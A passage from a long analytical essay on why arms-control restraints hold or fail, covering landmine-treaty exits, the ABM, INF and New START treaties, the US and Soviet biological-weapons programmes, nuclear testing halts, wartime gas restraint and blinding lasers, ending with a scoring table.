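Exposure to a land invasion explains the difference better than the length of the border with Russia. Finland's border is about 1,340 kilometres long and Norway's about 200, but Poland's, around the enclave of Kaliningrad, is about as short as Norway's. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania also border Belarus, which Russia used as a base for its attack on Kyiv in 2022. Norway's frontier lies in the thinly populated Arctic, far from its main cities, so mines would add less to its defence. Norway also had a greater stake in the ban, having hosted the conference that adopted the text in 1997,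 while Finland and Poland joined only in 2012.

The timing is also hard to explain by threat alone, because the five governments waited three years after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the reversal partly to political change in the United States and Finland, and to Finland's population and economy. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, which drew on the fighting in Ukraine. The war therefore changed what Finnish officials believed mines could do for them as well as how much they feared Russia. The exits fit the idea that a threat breaks restraint by raising a weapon's expected military value, and that this effect varies with how each country expects to fight.

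States that stayed in the landmine convention now have trouble working with allies that use mines. Sweden interprets the convention so strictly that its troops are not allowed to plan or operate alongside Finnish forces that use mines, even though the two countries expect to defend the region together.

### The end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. The idea was that neither side would need to keep adding missiles if the other could not shoot them down. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended six months later. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", an argument that was easy to make three months after the attacks of 11 September.

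But the attacks cannot have been the original reason. Bush had campaigned for missile defence in 2000 and said in May 2001 that the country had to move beyond the treaty. Congress had made national missile defence official policy in 1999, largely because of worries about North Korea and Iran. Those worries were sincere, and North Korea did later build long-range missiles. The September attacks did not involve missiles, but they made the withdrawal easier to defend at home, which was their main effect on the decision. Russia was also too weak at the time to impose serious consequences.

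The immediate consequences were mild. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range weapons, but that treaty had never entered into force, and in May 2002 Bush and Putin had already signed another that cut deployed warheads. The United States placed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and eventually had 44 there and in California, far too few to stop a large Russian attack. A more serious response came in March 2018, when Putin presented a set of new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said they were Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. This was partly a convenient justification, since some of the projects drew on Soviet research. But Russia also worried about what the American system might become, and without the treaty nothing legally limited its growth.

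### The end of the INF Treaty and New START

The United States cited Russia's 9M729 missile as its reason for leaving the INF Treaty in 2019. But China, which had never been a party to the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, and President Trump complained about both China and Russia when he announced his plan to leave in October 2018. If Russia had complied fully, the United States would have lost its legal case for withdrawal but would still have had China's missiles as a motive.

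Later events suggest that China mattered a great deal. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had forbidden. The US Army later took its Typhon launcher to the Philippines, which is within missile range of China but far from European Russia. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, nine months before it formally ended its moratorium on deploying such weapons.

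New START expired in February 2026 without either government invoking its supreme interests to withdraw. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two sides had used in 2021, and the war in Ukraine largely prevented them from negotiating a replacement. When Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat. He also said it was absurd to expect Russia to admit American inspectors after Ukrainian drones had struck its bomber bases with, he claimed, Western help. His complaint may have been a pretext, but it also shows how war worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector's notes on a bomber base are more useful to an enemy when the base is under attack.

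American aims had also changed, giving the United States reasons unrelated to Russia's conduct for not simply extending the old limits. It wanted an agreement that limited Russia's tactical weapons and included China, which refused to negotiate while its arsenal was so much smaller.

Russia's conditional moratorium included no inspections or data exchanges. The quickest way to exceed the old ceilings would be to load stored warheads onto missiles already in service, and satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

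## Why the renunciation of offensive biological weapons held in the United States and failed in the Soviet Union

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for inspections or a Soviet promise in return, and it has not rebuilt its arsenal. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against the same weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Both countries had large nuclear arsenals, able biologists and decades of experience with these weapons, so comparing them is a good way to test explanations of why restraint holds.

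### The review of 1969

Biological weapons spread living organisms that cause disease in people, animals or plants. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a complex run by the US Army Chemical Corps, with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, an open-air test site at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. The army stocked lethal agents as well as "incapacitating" agents, which were meant to make enemy soldiers too ill to fight. Large secret trials in the 1960s had suggested that such weapons could cause casualties over very wide areas, so President Richard Nixon was reviewing a program that appeared to work.

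Chemical weapons caused most of the political trouble. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway after a nerve gas test, and American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Congress began asking about biological weapons too, because the same corps ran both programmes.

Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in the spring of 1969, according to summaries of declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. He also wanted his staff to drop the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) because it lumped together two separate programmes. Once officials treated them separately, the government could give up one and keep the other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review on 28 May, but the Pentagon was slow to contribute, so Kissinger had to extend the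 deadline to October.

National Security Council staff admitted in their summary of the study that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons. On 30 October senior officials sent the options paper back for changes. According to minutes published by the Nixon Library (2019), they wanted a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, a distinction that has caused problems ever since.

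The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the main defenders of biological weapons. They wanted to keep an offensive option and the research behind it, partly as insurance against a Soviet surprise. Laird overrode them and favoured defensive research only. The president's science advisers also wanted to end the offensive programme.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, had been working against germ weapons for several years. While visiting Fort Detrick as a government consultant in 1963, he heard an officer praise them as much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason for the United States to avoid them. A country with a large and expensive nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from a cheap way of killing on the same scale, because poorer countries could copy it.

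### A weapon that added little

Nixon's officials thought nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." A president might hesitate to carry out that threat if the origin of an outbreak were uncertain, but the same uncertainty would be a reason not to retaliate with biological weapons either.

Biological weapons were also hard to use in battle. Disease takes days to develop, the weather affects where an agent goes, and an infection could reach friendly troops or civilians. A commander could not rely on these weapons to stop an advancing army. Nixon publicly spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

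The argument about poorer countries is harder to document as a motive. Jonathan Tucker, who also wrote a long study of the decision, considers it in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the American programme. He finds it plausible that officials feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in hostile hands. On this reading, they meant the renunciation to persuade other governments that germ weapons were not worth the effort, although secret American trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill. This makes it hard to cite the 1969 decision as proof that the weapons were useless. American officials held the narrower belief that the weapons added little to American power.

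Tucker thinks Vietnam was probably another factor, because the government was under heavy criticism for its use of herbicides there. The terms of the decision fit this explanation. Nixon gave up weapons that American forces were not using but exempted the herbicides and tear gas they were using. He also kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation.

### What Nixon gave up

Kissinger set out the decision in a top-secret order of 25 November 1969, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating, and Laird was to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks. Research would be for defence only, though it could include "those offensive aspects" of an agent that scientists needed to understand to protect against it. The CIA was to keep watching other countries' programmes. The order did not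 make the decision conditional on what the Soviet Union did.

The order did not mention toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins are not alive and do not spread from person to person, so the army could class them as chemical weapons and go on making them. In January 1970 Meselson privately circulated a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, which the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists as a key document. Officials gave Nixon the options of keeping toxins, keeping only those that chemists could make without organisms, or giving them all up. On 14 February he renounced all toxins, however they were made.

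The middle option would have been difficult to defend. A toxin has the same effect whichever way it is produced, and other governments would have had to trust the United States about which method a factory was using. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, but the military gain was too small to justify reopening a decision that had brought Nixon widespread praise.

The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. But in 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA employees had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin in defiance of the president's order.

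### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 because a joint ban on biological and chemical weapons looked unattainable. Its draft treaty would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged biological attacks, though it did not provide for routine inspection of laboratories. In his statement of 25 November 1969, Nixon backed the aims of the British draft but said the United States would seek to ensure that it included "necessary safeguards" (Nixon, 1969).

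The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it agreed to deal with biological weapons alone. The final text of the Biological Weapons Convention was weaker than the British draft. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

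American negotiators had several reasons to accept a treaty without inspections. Moscow would not admit inspectors, and a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from one that makes vaccines. Above all, the United States had already given up the weapons, so officials saw any Soviet restraint as a bonus and saw little point in losing it by holding out for inspections. Nixon called the convention a "jackass treaty" in a taped conversation.

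This reasoning made sense for American security but left the treaty with no way to catch cheating. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records.

### The Soviet programme

The fullest history of what followed is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by the arms control researchers Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who drew on interviews with former participants. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the convention, its leaders approved a large expansion that would use new genetic engineering techniques. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce run to about 60,000 people, many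 times the size of the American programme at any point.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly in March 1980, but could not inspect the site. Meselson found the Soviet account plausible for much of the 1980s. In 1992 he took a team to the city, and its study, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound on a single day. His long uncertainty shows how hard it was, even for an expert, to settle the matter from outside the country.

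Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts hid equipment and refused to answer questions, but the visitors still left convinced that they had seen an offensive programme. The visits are evidence that inspectors can recognise an industrial-scale programme even when their hosts obstruct them, though these inspectors probably could not have found a small hidden laboratory.

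Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. In April of that year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its military biological sites, and the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s.

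### Why Moscow built what Washington gave up

Low military value explains the American decision fairly well. Officials had judged before the decision that biological weapons added little to nuclear ones, so their low value is not merely inferred from the decision itself. The main dissenters were officers whom a defence secretary could overrule. But by the early 1970s the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so if the value of biological weapons depended only on the rest of a state's arsenal, it should have lost interest in them too.

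Soviet officers may have valued the weapons differently. Alibek described plans to use some of them in an all-out war and others far behind an enemy's front line. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas found little firm evidence of a developed military doctrine. Much of the push for expansion came from scientists. Yury Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new biology would produce better weapons. Soviet genetics had still not recovered from decades in which the state backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories, and military money was a way to rebuild it.

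The two governments therefore differed in who judged the weapons' value. In Washington, diplomats, science advisers and a sceptical defence secretary all had a say, and Congress and the press were watching. In Moscow, a small circle decided in secret, and the programme funded the institutes of the people best able to assess it.

Soviet officials also distrusted the Americans. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. American intelligence may have deepened the distrust. For years it passed false military information to Moscow through double agents, and some of that information apparently suggested that the United States was still working on germ weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas take this possibility seriously, but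 nobody has shown that the deception caused the Soviet expansion. Officials who wanted a programme for other reasons would also have found an American threat convenient.

Whatever its motives, the Soviet Union had little reason to fear the consequences of cheating. About 70 quarters passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. In the repeated game described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a punishment that far away counts for less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Even the American accusation of March 1980 came after 32 quarters, which would reduce the figure to about three per cent. The United States had also ruled out the punishment in that game, an arms race, by giving up the weapons unconditionally, which made its own renunciation stable but also made Soviet cheating safer.

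The moral norm against spreading disease does not explain the difference by itself. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war. The Soviet Union joined it in 1928, while the United States did not ratify it until 1975. In 1969, these formal commitments suggested that Moscow would be the more restrained. The norm had more effect in the United States because voters, scientists and members of Congress could press the government to respect it. In the Soviet Union it mostly affected appearances, as the government endorsed a ban on biological weapons and went to great lengths to hide that it was breaking it.

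In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that money, equipment and published science are not enough to make biological weapons. Success also depends on skills that people learn by working together over years, and on managers who let them share what they know. By her account, secrecy and rigid organisation held back the Soviet programme, which achieved less than its size would suggest, while the smaller American programme had worked better.

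The difficulty of developing biological weapons therefore doesn't explain the two decisions, since the United States had the more effective programme and stopped, while the Soviet Union had more trouble and carried on. Difficulty better explains why few other states have such weapons. Richard Guthrie, who writes the daily reports on the convention's meetings, credits the convention with a major part in keeping that number low in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's findings suggest that the difficulty of making the weapons also helped.

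### Why the Americans did not go back

The United States strongly suspected Soviet cheating from 1980 and formally accused Moscow of violations in a report to Congress in January 1984. Ronald Reagan's government was hostile to the Soviet Union, distrusted arms control and was building up almost every other part of the armed forces. It spent much more on defence against biological weapons, but it did not start making them again.

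The United States kept to its renunciation mainly because an American biological weapon would not have protected anyone from a Soviet one. Vaccines, detectors and protective equipment offered some defence, and the nuclear arsenal still offered deterrence. During the hydrogen bomb debate, officials had feared disaster if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, but they thought the country could live with a Soviet monopoly on biological weapons, so even clear evidence of Soviet cheating did not change their view. Restraint was also easier because the fullest evidence came only after 1989, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and seemed less dangerous each year.

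By then, restarting the programme would also have been difficult, because the army had given up its stocks, plants and skilled staff. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about the importance of shared skills, a new programme would have needed years to recover them. No branch of the armed forces had a germ weapons budget to defend or war plans that depended on such weapons. In 1990 Congress also made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons.

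Defensive research has led to disputes over what the renunciation allows. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents, to understand the threat. The government called the project defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention's ban on equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. A foreign government that secretly learned of such work could easily have mistaken it for a weapons programme.

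### Accusations and talks since 2025

The United States believes that the Soviet programme never fully ended. The State Department (2025) assessed in its April compliance report, which covers 2024, that Russia still has an offensive programme, in violation of the convention. It judged that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet effort, and cited continuing renovation at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viral weapons. It also found that North Korea has an offensive programme.

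The findings on China and Iran are weaker. The State Department said that Chinese military research on toxins "raises concerns" and that it could not tell whether China had eliminated a programme that ran until at least the late 1980s. It assessed that Iran had not given up its intention to do offensive research, but did not know whether Iran's leaders had ordered officials to keep that option open.

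Readers of the public report cannot check most of this. The renovated buildings could serve a weapons programme or a defensive one, and the strongest evidence is presumably secret. The accusation is credible because Russia has never given a full account of the Soviet programme and has made it a crime to disclose information about it. But American agencies were also confident in 2002, wrongly, that Iraq had biological weapons.

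In 2022 Russia became the first member to use the convention's complaint procedure, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation by the Security Council. In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry claimed that newly declassified American documents supported its case, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories where scientists studied dangerous pathogens. Public health laboratories also study such pathogens, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons.

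Even an ordinary outbreak can now become a diplomatic matter. In October 2026 the United States formally asked Moscow for more information about a reported plague scare in Russia (Knox, 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). After Sverdlovsk, American officials have reason to want details early, though the request was not an accusation under the convention.

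Members have tried before to add inspections to the convention. They negotiated a binding protocol from the mid-1990s until 2001, when the United States, which had kept its own promise, rejected the draft. American officials said that the protocol would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, another instance of the trade-off between transparency and security.

A working group set up in 2022 reopened the subject. Progress was slow in 2025. Guthrie's *Slow reading* (CBW Events, 2025) recounts that delegates at the December session spent all day reading through the draft report, then another two and a half hours in the evening. By the end of August 2026 they had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, but every member has to accept all of it, and Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. Trade was another obstacle. The Nuclear Threat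 Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a deep split between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep their right to block exports.

The American position on verification is unclear. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. In August 2026 American delegates in Geneva questioned wording that would make verification measures legally binding.

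The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors, because the draft would create another working group to discuss what verification might cover, and members would still have to decide whether any of it should be binding.

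## What lasting restraints have in common

Washington and Moscow have twice stopped testing nuclear weapons at the same time. The first halt began in November 1958 and lasted 34 months, while the current one has lasted more than three decades. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, the United States in September 1992 and China in July 1996, and none of the three has declared a nuclear explosion since. The two halts are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on why restraint lasts, because Washington and Moscow gave up the same activity both times.

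### Two halts in nuclear testing

The current halt began with promises as weak as Eisenhower's. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year Soviet moratorium in October 1991. A year later, President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached a nine-month halt, and Bill Clinton later extended the halt.

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 to replace such pledges with a permanent ban. It forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. The five main nuclear powers agree that this covers any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports 179 ratifications, but the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, so after thirty years the halt still depends mainly on each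 government's own decision.

Weapons designers needed tests much more in 1958 than in the 1990s. In 1958 the hydrogen bomb was only six years old, and designers were trying to make warheads small enough for new missiles. By September 1992 the United States had carried out 1,054 tests, as Losey recounts in *Experts* (2025), and had already tested the designs in its arsenal. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reported in 1995 that the country could stay confident in its existing weapons without testing them.

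Designers also had better substitutes for testing. The United States built a programme around supercomputers, giant lasers and subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Sakharov had proposed a similar mix of computers and partial experiments in the 1950s, when computers were far too weak to replace tests. The directors of the American weapons laboratories now report every year on whether the arsenal needs a nuclear test, and they have repeatedly found that it does not. These substitutes are another case of displacement, and they have made the halt easier for the armed forces to accept. They work better for maintaining old warheads than for proving very different new ones, so the halt still limits what designers can do.

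Detection has improved too. Nobody built the 170 control posts that experts proposed in 1958, but the CTBT's monitoring network, which detects tremors, sound waves and airborne radioactive particles, is already running. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) rates it as more effective than the treaty's negotiators expected. In 2006, with many of its stations unfinished, the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. But the treaty's provisions for inspecting a suspicious site do not apply until it takes effect, so a very small explosion could go undetected or leave a tremor that nobody can explain.

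The relative strength of the two sides helps explain why the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961, when it was behind in missiles and wanted a frightening display. It explains less about the current halt. In the 1990s China had the most catching up to do, having carried out only 45 tests. It kept testing until two months before it signed the treaty, apparently to finish a series on smaller warheads. But it has not openly tested since, even though it is now expanding its arsenal quickly.

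The political circumstances differed most. The moratorium ended during the Berlin crisis, while the current halt began as the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was collapsing. In August 1991 Kazakhstan closed the main Soviet test site, which was on its territory. But good relations explain the start of the halt better than its survival. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Russia invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. None of this led the United States, Russia or China to resume open testing, whereas Khrushchev had cited a handful of French tests as a reason to start again. The halt has most likely lasted because tests are now worth less to the countries that gave them up.

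### The strain since 2023

In November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the CTBT. He said this put Russia on the same footing as the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Four days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for American warheads, said that the planned tests would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Putin still told his officials to draft proposals on preparing for Russian tests. In Lederer (2026), *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, the UN's disarmament chief,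 Izumi Nakamitsu, warns that even considering a return to testing is dangerous.

The United States accuses China over a suspected explosion of about ten tons in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and from civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. The United States also stands by a contested 2019 assessment that Russia has tested in secret. China and Russia deny the charges.

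In October 2026 the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". The complaint about verification is fair for explosions this small, because Russia, China and the United States all run experiments at their old test sites, and outsiders can have trouble telling permitted ones from forbidden ones. But calling the norm an illusion goes too far. The United States averaged more than 20 tests a year from 1945 to 1992, and no major power has openly conducted one since 1996. If the accusations are true, the halt has failed only for the smallest explosions.

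Governments have begun to talk about that gap. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five powers discuss ways to detect tests of any yield. American and Chinese officials have also met quietly about the 2020 event. CNN reported in October that the Trump administration had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making that proposal.

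Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Four days earlier, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov had said that nuclear testing could resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then take commensurate measures, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

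### Who would gain from new tests

Specialists whom Losey interviewed thought a return to testing would hurt the United States, because other countries would follow and would have more to learn. The United States has exploded about 23 times as many devices as China, so it already holds most of the data that new tests would give its rivals. Hans Bethe's panel similarly argued in 1958 that a ban would preserve an American lead.

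Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, argues that testing is responsible because a country that knows its weapons work has a more credible deterrent. His argument would be strong if the laboratories doubted the weapons, but they have not said that they do. A better argument for testing is that China and Russia may already be learning from secret explosions while the United States abstains. Even if they are, American tests would free both countries to carry out larger, more informative ones.

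If the specialists are right, however, China has the most to gain from ending the halt. It would presumably prefer the United States to go first and take the blame, as American analysts thought Soviet leaders did in the spring of 1961.

### Poison gas in the Second World War

The main European powers did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although they broke most other limits on how they fought. They had all joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas but let them keep it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, according to CNAS.

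An earlier ban had failed. In 1899 European governments outlawed shells that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops instead opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas, which Germany argued was legal. Both sides were soon firing gas shells too, about 66 million by the end of the war. Yet gas caused less than one per cent of the war's deaths, roughly 90,000, because soldiers soon had masks.

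CNAS attributes the later restraint to this experience. In 1915 nobody knew whether gas could win the war, and Germany feared that France would use it first. By 1939 commanders expected gas to bring retaliation without changing the result. British plans for resisting a German invasion fit this account. The British expected ordinary bombs to work better against troops on the beaches and meant to use gas against captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. Watts (2015), however, calls the restraint "still-unexplained" in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*.

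Fear of retaliation must have helped restrain the use of gas, because low military value cannot be the whole explanation. Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows soldiers down and makes them shoot less accurately, and armies have accepted worse risks for smaller advantages. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. Moral revulsion does not explain why Germany refrained from using gas in battle, since its government was murdering people in gas chambers during the war. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but in 1943 a chemist told Hitler that the Allies probably had them as well.

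The ban on use also needed no inspectors. An army attacked with gas knows it at once and can retaliate within days. In the repeated game, the detection delay is therefore close to zero, which can sustain restraint even when cheating is quite tempting.

### Lasers that blind

Armies were developing battlefield lasers in the early 1990s, and campaigners feared soldiers would use them to blind people. The US Army alone had at least ten systems in development, though Watts thinks they were mainly meant to disrupt an enemy's optical equipment. A 1995 protocol to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. No state had used such a laser in war when Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* appeared in 2015, and CNAS still counted the ban as a success in 2022.

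The ban on blinding lasers restricts armed forces very little. They may still use lasers to aim weapons, even if this sometimes blinds people by accident, and to dazzle an enemy temporarily, as American troops did in Iraq. Crootof thinks these alternatives were one reason for the ban's success. They also strengthened the case against blinding, since permanent injury looked unnecessary when a dazzler could do much the same job.

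It is morally odd that the law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but allows one that burns the soldier to death, a contrast that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out. The Red Cross had defended the ban by arguing that blindness is uniquely disabling and that no device can replace sight. Whether or not that argument is right, a weapon's reputation clearly depends on more than the suffering it causes.

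The ban has not faced a hard test. CNAS suggests that if future armies used lasers widely for other purposes and often blinded people by accident, some would soon start blinding people deliberately.

### What researchers think makes restraint last

Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, scholars of the law of war, separately studied past attempts to control weapons. Both found that the success of these attempts depends most on how effective the weapon is. Watts distinguishes effective weapons that reach targets nothing else can, such as aircraft and submarines, from those that might decide a war, above all nuclear weapons. States have rarely given up either kind.

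Crootof combined their findings into a list of twelve conditions that favour a ban. Several concern the weapon's usefulness: it works badly, other means can do the same job, or armed forces do not yet rely on it. Others concern its effects and reputation: it causes needless suffering, strikes civilians and soldiers alike, or is notorious enough to provoke a public campaign. The rest include a clear and narrow ban, committed governments and a way to identify violations.

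In their CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reduce the problem to whether states want restraint and whether it is feasible. States' desire for restraint depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether each side can check that the other is complying, and how many countries have to agree.

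They illustrate the first question with nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because chemical weapons are less useful. On the second question, they find that "no gas" is easier to obey in war than rules like those for submarines, which allowed some attacks and forbade others.

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre also think that fear of retaliation restrains states more than law does. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." The American renunciation of biological weapons is an exception, but it was a peacetime decision about weapons that officials did not much want.

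Scharre and Lamberth see almost no link between a restraint's legal status and its success. In the CNAS historical table, informal restraints even seem to do better than treaties, since all six are classed as at least partly successful while several binding treaties are classed as failures. But the table leaves out the test moratorium of 1958, an informal restraint that collapsed. The informal restraints on any such list are likely to be the ones that worked, because those that fail, unlike broken treaties, often leave no text or date for historians to list.

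### Scoring the cases

The table below scores the main restraints discussed so far on five of these factors. Military value means how much officials in the relevant state expected the weapon or activity to add at the time, given their alternatives. The table omits the hydrogen bomb because the United States never held back from it. The landmine ban has two rows because five members left and others, such as Norway, stayed.

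| Restraint | Military value | Perceived horror | Clear line | Breach easy to see | Parties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | High | Medium | Yes | Mostly | 3 | Broke after 34 months |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | Medium | Medium | Yes | Yes | 3 at first | Held |
| Testing halt since the 1990s | Medium | Medium | Mostly | Mostly | 5 | Held so far |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | High | High | No | Yes | Many | Broke in war |
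| Gas between European powers, 1939–45 | Medium | High | Yes | Yes | Several | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | High | Yes | Mostly | Many | Held |
| Landmines: the five that left | High | High | Yes | Mostly | Many | Ended by withdrawal |
| Landmines: Norway | Medium | High | Yes | Mostly | Many | Held |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | High | Low | Mostly | Yes | 2 | Ended by withdrawal |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | High | High | Yes | Partly | 2 | Disputed breach, then withdrawal |
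| New START, 2010 | Medium | High | Yes | Mostly | 2 | Expired |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Low | High | Partly | No | 1 | Held |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed | High | Partly | No | Many | Broke in secret |

Military value best separates the restraints that lasted from those that ended. All five restraints on something officials valued highly have ended, while six of the seven with a medium or low score have held. The exception, New START, expired under its own terms. The Soviet biological programme fits less well because it is still unclear how much military use Soviet leaders expected from it.

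The value of a weapon depends heavily on what else a state can use. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground nuclear tests, the current halt in testing allows simulation, and the ban on blinding lasers allows dazzlers. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Substitutes do not guarantee that a restraint will last, however. The United States had missiles on ships and aircraft throughout the INF Treaty, but still wanted to put them on land once China had built a large force of land-based missiles.

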